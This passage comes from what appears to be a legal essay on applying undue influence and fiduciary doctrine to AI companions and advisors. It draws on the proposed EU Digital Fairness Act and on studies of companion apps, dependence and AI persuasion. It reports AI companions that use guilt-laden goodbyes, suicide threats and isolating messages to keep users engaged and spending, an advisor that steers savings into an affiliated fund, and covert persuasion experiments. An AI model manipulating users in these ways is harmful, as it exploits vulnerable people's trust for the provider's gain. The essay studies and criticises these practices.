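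The European Commission proposed the latest initiative, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on November 11, 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers, with a regulation that keeps the directive's substance, applies directly in every member state, and adds new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on it, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

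The proposal would help with proof mostly by reducing what anyone has to show. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so no one would have to prove that a particular person was deceived. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and a breach of any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice.

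Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the list of ten banned designs, which includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Existing law often prohibited these designs already, but regulators had to show that they were unfair through complex legal assessments, and the designs spread. A ban on pressing people to change their minds seems relevant to Anna, but it is unclear whether it would cover a companion's emotional appeal in conversation.

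The proposal would also specify that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, regard this as a clarification of existing law. It matters for AI companions because Anna's decision to stay would count even before she bought any virtual gifts.

Sibony and colleagues also welcome the recognition that circumstances, not only age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness may not, even though Domínguez de Olazábal points out that it can change how someone responds to commercial pressure.

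Article 17 covers addictive features, including certain AI interactions, and mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that the switch could become a convenient defence for manipulation. In Anna's case, the provider would tell the court that she could have turned the feature off and did not, even though she left it on because of her attachment to the companion.

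For AI advisors, the most useful clause covers agents that make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that a consumer could generally let such an agent buy things without asking each time. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever settings she had chosen. The lawyers compare the clause to a human agent's duty of loyalty.

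The clause would make proof considerably easier. A user would have to show that the payment existed and that the agent did not disclose it, but not that it affected the recommendation. The provider's accounts should record any such payment. However, this article does not cover financial services, so the clause would not help someone whose AI advisor steered her into a bad investment product.

### Requests to reverse the burden of proof

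Before drafting the proposal, the Commission consulted on going further by reversing the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting the information to prove a trader's wrongdoing, according to *Digital Regulation*, a publication by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Consumer and digital rights groups were in favour of shifting the burden. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asked for businesses to have to prove compliance "if consumers signal potential misconduct". In a DSA Observatory policy brief (2026), the researchers Albert, Sax and Helberger argued that unfair practices may be hidden in a digital service's architecture, and that the technology can manipulate people precisely because it can conceal what it is doing. They want traders to explain a practice meaningfully and disclose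 the relevant evidence once there is an indication that it is unfair. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), from the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), proposed a narrower rule, under which addictive design would be presumed unfair if it removes the cues that prompt people to stop or uses emotional profiling.

Like the presumption of undue influence, these requests would make the better informed party explain itself. But BEUC and the DSA Observatory would require the claimant to show much less first than *Etridge* does. On BEUC's wording, a complaint might be enough. EDRi's version is easier to apply because it names the features that would trigger it, although a user would still need a way to find out that a company was profiling her emotions.

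The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposed reversing the burden of proof, saying it would encourage "defensive over-compliance". It also argued that consumer, data protection and digital laws already cover the practices in question. This second argument is weaker for AI companions than it may be for subscription traps, because legal rights do little for users who cannot prove a violation.

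It is unclear whether the proposal reverses the burden of proof anywhere. The European Commission lists the subjects of its new rules, from dark patterns and influencer marketing to addictive design and prices. It does not list a change in the burden of proof, although it also mentions "horizontal measures". bevh, a German trade association for online retailers, reads the text differently. In a press release, APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), its lawyer Elisa Rudolph complains that traders will have to prove they did not know that an advertising target group included vulnerable customers.

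Rudolph does not name the article she has in mind. The provisions on personalised advertising and pricing, at least as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes them, count against a reversal of the burden of proof. They restrict the targeting of minors, and some pricing aimed at minors or vulnerable people, only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" whom it is dealing with. Under such a rule, the other side would normally have to prove what the trader knew. Rudolph also has an interest in making the proposal sound burdensome, so her remark is weak evidence of a general reversal.

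The directive that the proposal would replace already reverses the burden of proof in a small way. Courts and authorities can require a trader to supply evidence for its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This works well against a company that advertises a 20-hour battery life, but it would help Anna less, because her provider could say that it didn't mean anyone to take the companion's fear as a statement of fact.

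## Deciding which AI relationships and dealings raise the presumption

A presumption of undue influence could help Anna where these laws do not, because the provider would have to explain why she spent the money. To raise it, she would have to prove that she trusted or depended on the other party, and that her spending went beyond what such a relationship readily accounts for. Courts developed both requirements for dealings between people. No court seems to have applied them to an AI companion or advisor, so the only guides are the older cases and legal scholars' proposals.

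Australian law professors Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that the doctrine of undue influence generally applies to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define.

The system's lack of sentience is probably the smaller difficulty, since the presumption does not depend on bad intentions. Some laws do require intent, but *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's inner state, since courts routinely infer or impute it. It matters more that humans define the system's purposes, because this identifies someone who can be held responsible for its influence.

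Other scholars think the doctrine needs to change before it can help. In *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, Keren (2023) objects that courts mostly use it for very vulnerable people exploited by someone close to them. She would extend it to all contractual manipulation, including digital designs that exploit weaknesses everyone has. In *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, a doctoral thesis on English and Italian law, Faraoni (2024) examines AI that studies people's data without their noticing and finds a motive that will get them to sign a contract. Existing doctrines do not cover this because nobody has deceived the customer, so Faraoni proposes a new ground for treating the contract as invalid.

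Both describe a real gap, but a presumption is a poor way to fill it. A large gift to a solicitor is suspicious because the client trusted the solicitor. Without that trust, a court would presume wrongdoing just because a company had used data to sell something. A shopper influenced by a program she never noticed needs a different rule, such as the EU's proposed ban on manipulative interfaces.

### When reliance becomes trust

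More than a decade ago, Balkin and another American law professor, Jonathan Zittrain, proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". Like lawyers, the platforms would have owed the people they served duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Scholars debated the idea at length, but it never became established in law.

In April 2026, Marks argued in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the proposal failed because digital platforms were the wrong target. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation by the user, and a vulnerability that comes from trust, and platforms have none of these. But companies now market AI systems as advisors, therapists, agents and companions, and these systems encourage that kind of trust.

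Marks would make fiduciary duties depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. The system's presentation of itself is the new factor. A company may never call its product a therapist, but the product may still tell a user to think of it as one. Marks would hold the deployer responsible, meaning the company that made the system available to the user.

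Marks places AI systems on a spectrum of self-presentation, from those that companies deliberately market for roles fiduciaries have traditionally filled to those that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed. A general assistant that is advertised for writing emails but tells a grieving user it will always be there for her would presumably fall in between. A system's position affects both whether duties exist and who owes them. The deployer would owe only duties that match what the system undertook, not everything a doctor or lawyer owes, and it could not escape those duties with standard terms of service.

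Fiduciary duties would apply all the time, whereas a presumption of undue influence matters only when a particular dealing looks suspicious. Marks's factors are still useful for the presumption, but actual reliance should matter most. Someone who depends heavily on a modest, unadvertised system is much more exposed to influence than someone who never believed the advertising. The wives in *Etridge* did not have to show that their husbands had promoted themselves as trustworthy.

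Commentators disagree about whether courts could impose fiduciary duties without new legislation. Marks thinks they could do so now. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief on AI agents, considers it unlikely because agency law requires the person giving instructions to control the agent directly. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) accepts that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty, but argues that a company should acquire one if it designs a system to behave like an advisor.

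This disagreement matters less for undue influence, because a claimant does not have to prove an agency relationship or an existing duty of loyalty. The recipient in *Johnson v Buttress* was only a kind relative by marriage, and the presumption arose because of how much the elderly donor depended on her.

Family law gives another reason to take dependence on AI seriously. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington argues that people become attached to a companion, and vulnerable as a result, much as they do with other people, even though it does not return their affection. Family law often has to correct imbalances of power in close relationships, and she would apply its lessons to the imbalance between technology companies and users. She does not want the law to treat chatbots as spouses. In an interview for Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she suggests that the law may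 need a new category and says that companies which build for trust "inherit duties of care".

Huntington's argument is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a person can depend on software, but it is less helpful in deciding whether a dealing calls for explanation. If a user in love with his AI companion buys it a virtual necklace, the provider could argue that he was naturally generous, as spouses are. But a gift between spouses benefits the person the giver loves, whereas the necklace benefits only the provider, which receives the money.

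### A fixed list or proof in each case

A legislature could list the AI systems whose relationships with users count as relationships of trust, as English judges have done for solicitors and doctors, or it could leave each user to prove dependence. With a list, providers would know in advance when to be careful, and users would not have to argue about their private lives.

People do not always use products for their advertised purpose. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had formed romantic relationships with AI systems between the ages of 18 and 25. Six had done so with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. If the presumption covered only users of listed companion apps, it would exclude those six but include someone who had just downloaded Replika out of curiosity.

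Labels are also easy to change, and a legislature would struggle to keep up. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to at least 337 by July 2025.

Requiring proof of the relationship in each case avoids these problems and has precedent. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* explains that courts have no fixed list of fiduciary relationships and use factors to recognise new ones. The usual objection is that such proof is burdensome, and California's legislature acted on carers partly because their relationships were so hard to reconstruct. That objection is weaker for AI, because the relationship consists largely of written messages.

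The best rule would probably presume a relationship of trust once someone has regularly used a product marketed as a companion, therapist or personal advisor for, say, three months, unless the provider shows otherwise. Users of other systems would have to prove dependence. Providers should be able to dispute the relationship, even though solicitors cannot, because many people open a companion app just to play, while people consult solicitors for advice. The three-month threshold is arbitrary, as is the 90-day threshold in California's statute.

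### What a user could show

The duration of a relationship is the easiest thing to prove, but by itself it is weak evidence of dependence, since people also use ordinary tools like calculators for decades. Four of Chen and Hiniker's participants had been in their relationships for one to three months, and four for more than a year. How often someone talks to the system, and about what, is better evidence of whether they depend on it.

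Memory features are better evidence because they can make a system seem to know the user. One woman in the study said she grew fonder of her companion as the app kept records and adapted to her. Another believed hers cared about her because it would suddenly mention a small detail from days before. The provider decides whether to build such a feature, so this evidence also connects the user's trust to a design choice.

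A user's disclosures can show that she treated the system as a confidant, and the system's replies can show whether it encouraged her to do so. One participant complained to his AI companion that his family did not understand his autism, and it replied that its own family had hated it for being autistic. The companion had no family and was not autistic, but he felt that they could relate to each other.

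The strongest evidence of undue influence is that a user had begun to rely on the system's judgment. One woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily, and it praised her for protecting herself. She said she then trusted it more and asked for its opinion more often. A user of an AI advisor could show this reliance quite precisely by counting how many of its suggestions she followed and how often she checked them elsewhere.

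Isolation matters because friends and relatives are most likely to object to a foolish purchase. Another participant's companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with her boyfriend instead of with it. But the evidence can also help the provider. When one woman said she wanted to get out and meet people, her companion told her this might be good for her, although it added that she would always have it.

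Chen and Hiniker's study gives examples of this kind of evidence but does not establish how common it is. They recruited volunteers online who all had romantic relationships with AI, and most of the 13 who supplied chat excerpts chose which ones to share.

Finally, a user could rely on the provider's marketing. A provider that advertises a friend who will always be there will find it hard to argue that no sensible person would have become attached. The marketing can show that the provider invited attachment, though it cannot prove that a particular user was attached.

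### Where AI differs from a solicitor or a carer

Even with this evidence, a provider could argue that an AI system is too unlike a solicitor or a carer for the doctrine to apply, partly because the software influences the user but the company receives the money. Undue influence law already deals with similar cases. In *Etridge*, the husbands allegedly influenced their wives and the banks took the security. A bank could lose its rights if it had reason to suspect a problem and did not take reasonable steps to check that the wife understood. English courts can also take back a gift from an innocent recipient if it resulted from someone else's undue influence.

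A provider is much more closely connected to its companion than a bank is to a customer's husband. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) describes AI companionship as a three-party relationship in which the provider controls what the companion is. When providers update their companions, users report grief and betrayal. Huntington similarly argues that users feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are really in one with a technology company.

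The number of users is a more serious difference. A carer knows the person she looks after, while a provider may have millions of users, most of whom no employee has heard of. But size does not exempt a company from the doctrine. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy*, an English case from the 1970s, an elderly farmer had relied on his local bank for advice and charged his farmhouse to it as security for his son's business debts. The Court of Appeal set the charge aside, although the bank had many other customers. Similarly, under Marks's proposal, the company's duties would come from a specific relationship, so it would not owe them to all its users.

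The number of users should affect how strict the test is. Huntington cites more than 20 million users for Character.AI. If only one in a thousand could raise the presumption, that one company would still face 20,000 possible claims. This is a good reason to require a dealing that calls for explanation, and not to treat dependence alone as enough.

The doctrine is about the abuse of trust, however the trust began, so it can apply even if users of companion apps went looking for an attachment and, as providers could argue, got what they paid for. Clients go looking for solicitors too, and Miss Allcard chose to join the sisterhood. Users also don't always initiate the attachment. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had been discussing a topic with a chatbot, which wrote an essay about it and ended by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be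 willing. Still, if a user wanted an expensive romantic fantasy, the provider has a simple explanation for some of the spending.

The model's developer and the app's operator may also be different companies. *AI Agents are not ready* raises this objection about AI agents, arguing that the company that trained the model, the one that built the app, the suppliers of tools and data, and the user all shape what the agent does, and that none of them fits the legal role of agent. Marks would hold the deployer responsible, while Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose a duty of loyalty on both the developer and the deployer. The law firm ZwillGen starts from the principle that liability should follow control, and notes that developers control a model's core behaviour while operators control matters such as its permissions.

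For undue influence, the remedy suggests that the claim should be against whoever received the money, normally the provider, because that party has to return it. The provider can then seek a contribution from the developer if their contract allows it. This way, the user doesn't have to work out which company caused the behaviour, though the provider may need records that only the developer holds.

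Sometimes another user created the AI character. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion on Character.AI that threatened suicide when she tried to leave it. Another user had based the character on someone with a mental illness in a book. The provider could fairly say that it did not create the character. But it would have kept any money she paid to stop the threats, and it was better able than she was to prevent them.

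### Which dealings call for explanation

Every business tries to influence its customers. Tjong Tjin Tai observes in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* that contract law allows influence through marketing and sales skill unless it becomes an abusive commercial practice, and that there is hardly any theory of where the boundary lies. The presumption partly avoids this problem because a court only has to decide whether the resulting dealing is so odd that the provider should explain it, not whether each message was acceptable.

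Virtual gifts and upgrades can meet that test, though most will not. People spend money on entertainment, and one participant in the study thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped his mental health. Courts would have to look at the amount, the user's means and any sudden change in spending. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a reported case of a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. That might be modest spending for a millionaire, but it would be alarming for someone living on a pension. Courts should count purchases together if they form a pattern, as Miss Allcard's gifts over several years did, because a provider could otherwise avoid the rule by selling everything for €5.

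Steering a user towards an affiliated product is the clearest case for the presumption, since the provider has a financial reason to give bad advice. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine an AI agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. Erickson's example is a platform that answers questions about small business loans and is funded by payday lenders. The sum need not be large relative to the user's wealth, because the hidden interest itself needs explaining. But the user may never find out about that interest, and a single overpriced hotel room is not worth a lawsuit, so Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private claims alone would keep companies honest.

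Figueroa wants the law to prohibit undisclosed advertising in intimate conversation. A prohibition suits small purchases better than a presumption does, because nobody has to prove dependence. If an AI companion recommends a £12 face cream, the purchase hardly calls for explanation, but the advertiser's undisclosed payment might justify a fine.

Subscription renewals are usually too ordinary to raise the presumption. A monthly fee for a service someone uses is like the reasonable legal fee that Lord Nicholls did not want courts to suspect. This limits the presumption's usefulness, because companions may do much of their persuading when users try to leave. One participant decided to delete her app after an exam, and her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. If she had renewed for a month, she could still have tried to use the messages to prove actual undue influence. A lifetime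 subscription costing several hundred pounds, bought minutes after such a farewell, would be much easier to call suspicious.

Personal data benefits providers, but it does not fit the test well. People normally use an AI companion by telling it about their lives, so the disclosure needs no special explanation, though selling the information to advertisers might. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose requiring companies to get informed consent for any use of the data beyond carrying out the user's instructions. They compare a company that exploits such data to a lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets. A direct rule seems better than a presumption here, because the deal is hard to undo once a company has sold the data or trained a model on it.

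Time is also valuable to a provider that profits from keeping people engaged. Chen and Hiniker found that some AI companions kept asking follow-up questions at natural stopping points. But a court cannot return the user's time, and the user has made no gift or contract for the court to set aside. Time spent is better used as evidence that the user depended on the system.

### Harm that brings the provider no gain

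The presumption fits self-harm cases poorly. A court can reasonably ask why a trusted party ended up with someone's money, because the gain suggests a motive. A provider gains nothing when a user hurts himself, and has much to lose. It may have profited from the user's earlier dependence, and a family could ask it to return suspicious payments, but that would compensate them for only a trivial part of the harm. New York State gives some older people free AI companions, so a person could come to depend on one without paying its provider.

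Negligence and product liability are more suitable because they compensate people for injury whether or not the defendant gained, but claims under them are still hard to prove. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) notes that existing enforcement mechanisms do not handle psychological damage well, and recommends that the EU's AI Act recognise harm from dependency and emotional manipulation even when there is no physical harm.

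A user who receives bad advice from which the provider gains nothing might be able to claim for negligent misstatement, which means that someone carelessly gave information or advice to a person entitled to rely on it. In the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, Wong argues that UK Supreme Court authority probably supports a duty of care for chatbot providers, although no court has settled the question. He expects the hardest issue to be the scope of the duty, which would depend heavily on what the provider said the chatbot could do. A provider that advertises an "intelligent assistant" might have to meet the standard of a human secretary. Wong doubts that a general disclaimer would remove the duty entirely, but he also doubts that a provider should be liable for everything a user can trick a chatbot into saying.

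The only decision he finds directly on point is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The case is a weak precedent because the tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars and cited no authority for the duty of care, but it shows that a user can win such a claim without proving that the company gained from the mistake.

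A changed belief is an even harder case. In Smakman's scenario, an AI companion makes a user's politics more intolerant. The user has given the provider nothing, and a court cannot restore his old opinions. If a political group had paid the provider to persuade him, the provider would have a gain to explain, but there would still be no transaction to undo. Negligent misstatement would not help him unless he had relied on a false statement and suffered a recognised loss. Regulators will probably have to provide protection against this kind of harm.

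### A companion, an investment and a pair of headphones

This example is invented. Tomás lives alone in Cork and has talked to an AI companion most nights for 14 months. The provider advertises it as "someone who is always on your side". The companion remembers what he tells it, including how his brother died. He has stopped seeing his friends since it told him they did not understand him. He has paid €15 a month, or €210 in total. One night the companion tells him it is frightened and feels itself fading. Over the next six weeks he spends €6,200 on upgrades and gifts for it, nearly three months' take-home pay.

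Irish courts use a test similar to the English one, and Tomás has a good case for the presumption. His dependence is clear from the length of the relationship, what he confided and his withdrawal from his friends, and the advertising shows that the provider invited it. The spending calls for explanation because it is nearly 30 times what he had paid before and more than he can easily afford. He does not have to prove that the message about fading caused the spending, though the timing makes an innocent explanation less likely. If he had spent €150 a month from the beginning, and could afford it, the provider could readily explain the spending by saying that he liked the product.

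Ruth, an American with $95,000 in savings, has used an AI advisor for a year. The provider calls it "your personal financial advisor". She has connected her accounts to it and followed nearly all its suggestions without checking them. It suggests moving $40,000 from an index fund into another fund, and she does. She later learns that the provider's sister company runs the new fund and charges 1.1 percent a year, while the index fund charged 0.1 percent. The difference costs her $400 a year.

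Ruth's case differs from Tomás's because there is nothing strange about investing $40,000. The affiliation is what needs explaining. If the advisor had recommended an unconnected fund that then fell by half, Ruth could have complained of bad advice but not of a suspicious gain. She may also find the relationship easier to prove. The Cato Institute's *AI Will Revolutionise Financial Advice* notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2017 on how the fiduciary duties in securities law apply to automated investment advisers. If the provider is an investment adviser under that law, it already owes her a duty of loyalty, and she may have a more direct claim for breach of it. The presumption would matter more if the provider maintained that it offered only general information.

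Priya uses a general assistant a few times a week for recipes and emails. She asks it about headphones and buys the $180 pair it recommends, and the provider earns an undisclosed commission. The nondisclosure may break consumer protection rules, but the purchase should not raise a presumption of undue influence, because she did not depend on the assistant and had an ordinary reason to buy headphones. If she spent the next year discussing her divorce with the assistant every night, and then moved her savings into a fund affiliated with the provider at the assistant's suggestion, she would be in much the same position as Ruth.

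## Testing whether the presumption would usually be right

Tomás and Ruth could probably both raise the presumption, even though their providers may have done nothing wrong. How much that should worry a court depends on the reason for having the presumption.

Some presumptions rest on probability, as Lord Nicholls thought the presumption of undue influence did. Others rest on who holds the evidence. Defenders of caregiver statutes justify them this way, and the argument works even if most carers are honest, as long as honest carers can prove their honesty. A presumption can also rest on a policy of protection, as Lord Justice Cotton's did in *Allcard v Skinner*, and then it may be worth having even if it is often wrong.

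Only the argument from probability makes a prediction that data could refute. A proper test would need a sample of people who depended on an AI system and then gave its provider a suspicious amount of money, and a reliable way to tell which of them the system had manipulated. Nobody seems to have such a sample. But researchers have studied how often AI companions try to manipulate people, whether chatbots make their users dependent, and how easily chatbots change people's minds.

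### Saying goodbye to a companion

The best evidence of attempted manipulation concerns the moment when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative.

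In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4 percent) were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The most common kind made the user feel that they were leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned, or described it grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. It was also the only one of the six that did not sell premium add-ons at the time. Companion apps can evidently let users leave without manipulating them, so a presumption based on how such apps generally behave would be unfair to Flourish.

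These rates are per goodbye, and across three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 percent, though more often in long ones. Even so, at the average rate for the five apps, a regular user who said goodbye ten times would have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one manipulative reply, if each reply was independent of the others. This makes it easy to believe Anna when she says that her companion pleaded with her. It helps much less in deciding whether the pleading made her spend £6,000, because contented customers get the same messages.

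De Freitas and colleagues then tested in experiments whether the replies worked. In the main one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, after which people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective said that Jessie wanted to say one more thing before they went. People who got it sent 3.60 further messages on average, against 0.23 after the neutral reply. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" comes from this increase, which in absolute terms was about three more messages and 82 more seconds.

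Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. This does look like influence that works around a person's judgement, but staying a minute longer out of politeness is much less serious than making a large purchase. The reply most like the one Anna received, in which Jessie said it needed the user and begged them not to leave, had the weakest effect of the five.

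In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This slightly weakens the case for a rule based on trust and dependence, because the tactic does not seem to need a relationship. But fifteen minutes is too short to form much of a relationship, and an appeal to guilt may work much better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

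The researchers also asked 1,137 people to judge the replies. These people were no more likely to think the company deserved to be sued over the "one more thing" reply than over a neutral one, but they were more likely to think so about the reply that described grabbing the user's arm. If real users react the same way, many lawsuits will concern crude tactics, and users may never complain about the subtle ones that work best.

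None of these experiments measured spending or lasting harm. The participants were paid volunteers who had just met Jessie, and nobody checked on them months later. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the companies told the models to give these replies or the models learned them in training. That gap would weaken a claim of fraud more than a claim of undue influence.

### Do chatbots make people dependent?

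A user who invokes the presumption has to prove her own dependence, so she does not need a study showing that other people are dependent. The research is relevant instead to how far the provider's design produces dependence. Lonely people may use chatbots heavily because they are already lonely, and a provider could offer this as an innocent explanation for much of their spending.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. These assignments made little difference. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people who used the engaging voice finished 0.11 points below people who typed, after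 adjusting for time spent. People who discussed personal topics finished 0.06 points below those who could discuss anything.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The regression coefficient for daily use was 0.10 on the dependence scale and 0.03 on a four-point loneliness scale. Fang and colleagues controlled for people's starting scores, but participants chose how long to talk, so something else may have caused both the longer use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all did harm.

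A court would most like to know whether a different design would have left the user better off. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) include this comparison in their definition of harm, along with a comparison to having no companion at all. They acknowledge that most of the causal links they propose are hypotheses for others to test.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested one of these links well in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, because they varied the design itself. They altered the internal computations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it either warm and eager for a relationship or cold and formal. In the larger of their two trials, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions raised people's sadness at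 the end of a conversation by 6.04 points on a 100-point scale, and their reliance on the model by 2.71 points, compared with the cold versions.

The pattern over time is more troubling than the size of these effects. People found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed but felt sadder about parting from them, and the month of conversations did not discernibly improve their mental or social health. This is good evidence that a design choice can increase attachment without benefiting the user. But part of the difference comes from the cold versions, which few companies would want to sell. Giving the model access to earlier chats did not change how engaging or likeable people found it, so memory features may be weaker evidence of attachment than users' own accounts suggest.

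The two trials also found different effects of conversation topic. Kirk and colleagues found that discussing emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.61 points, while personal conversation slightly lowered dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The trials used different comparison conversations and different measures, since reliance included acting on the model's advice. A court should hesitate before treating intimate conversation as proof of dependence.

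Four weeks is short compared with Tomás's 14 months. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people. These links were small. The standardised coefficient between intensity of use and time spent with others in person was -0.17, and the indirect links with wellbeing were only 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers measured current use and social contact in the same survey, so isolation may have led to the use. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using the app.

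Other work gives further reason for caution. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day randomised trial of 183 people in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. Researchers may also be measuring dependence poorly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' accounts of their own dependence did not match some existing measures, particularly those that relied on time spent.

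These average effects are too small to suggest that most regular users depend on a chatbot in the sense that undue influence law requires. But a rise of six points in sadness could mean that everyone felt slightly sad or that a few people were distraught, and those few would be the ones who sued.

### Open and hidden persuasion

AI can change people's minds when someone uses it to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

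The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, which is closer to the concern of undue influence law. People talked either to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots persuaded people to buy things. Still, small donations from a bonus are weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to give away their savings.

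AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Each of its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Giving people facts is ordinarily open persuasion, which the law allows. But inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. A user misled by false information might have a stronger case for misrepresentation than for undue influence.

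The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A purchase soon after a persuasive conversation is therefore much more suspicious than one many months later, unless the persuasion continued. Tomás began spending right after his companion told him it was fading. Anna would have a stronger case if she could show that hers kept pleading over the six months.

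Claims of gradual hidden influence need a different kind of experiment, because the users who make them were not taking part in a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to spend the next eight weeks arguing against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

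The hidden campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller measure of opinion, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the hidden group never saw the argument. The messages also had little effect on the people who saw them. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue saw more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. The hidden campaign had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot, 0.060 standard deviations against 0.021, but the difference could easily have been chance. People did notice something,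 because they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This counts heavily against presuming that a chatbot slowly changed someone's mind. If the estimate of 1 point is right, a court that presumed hidden influence had changed every exposed user's vote would nearly always be wrong. A companion could still make its user's politics more intolerant, as in Smakman's scenario, but the user should have to prove it.

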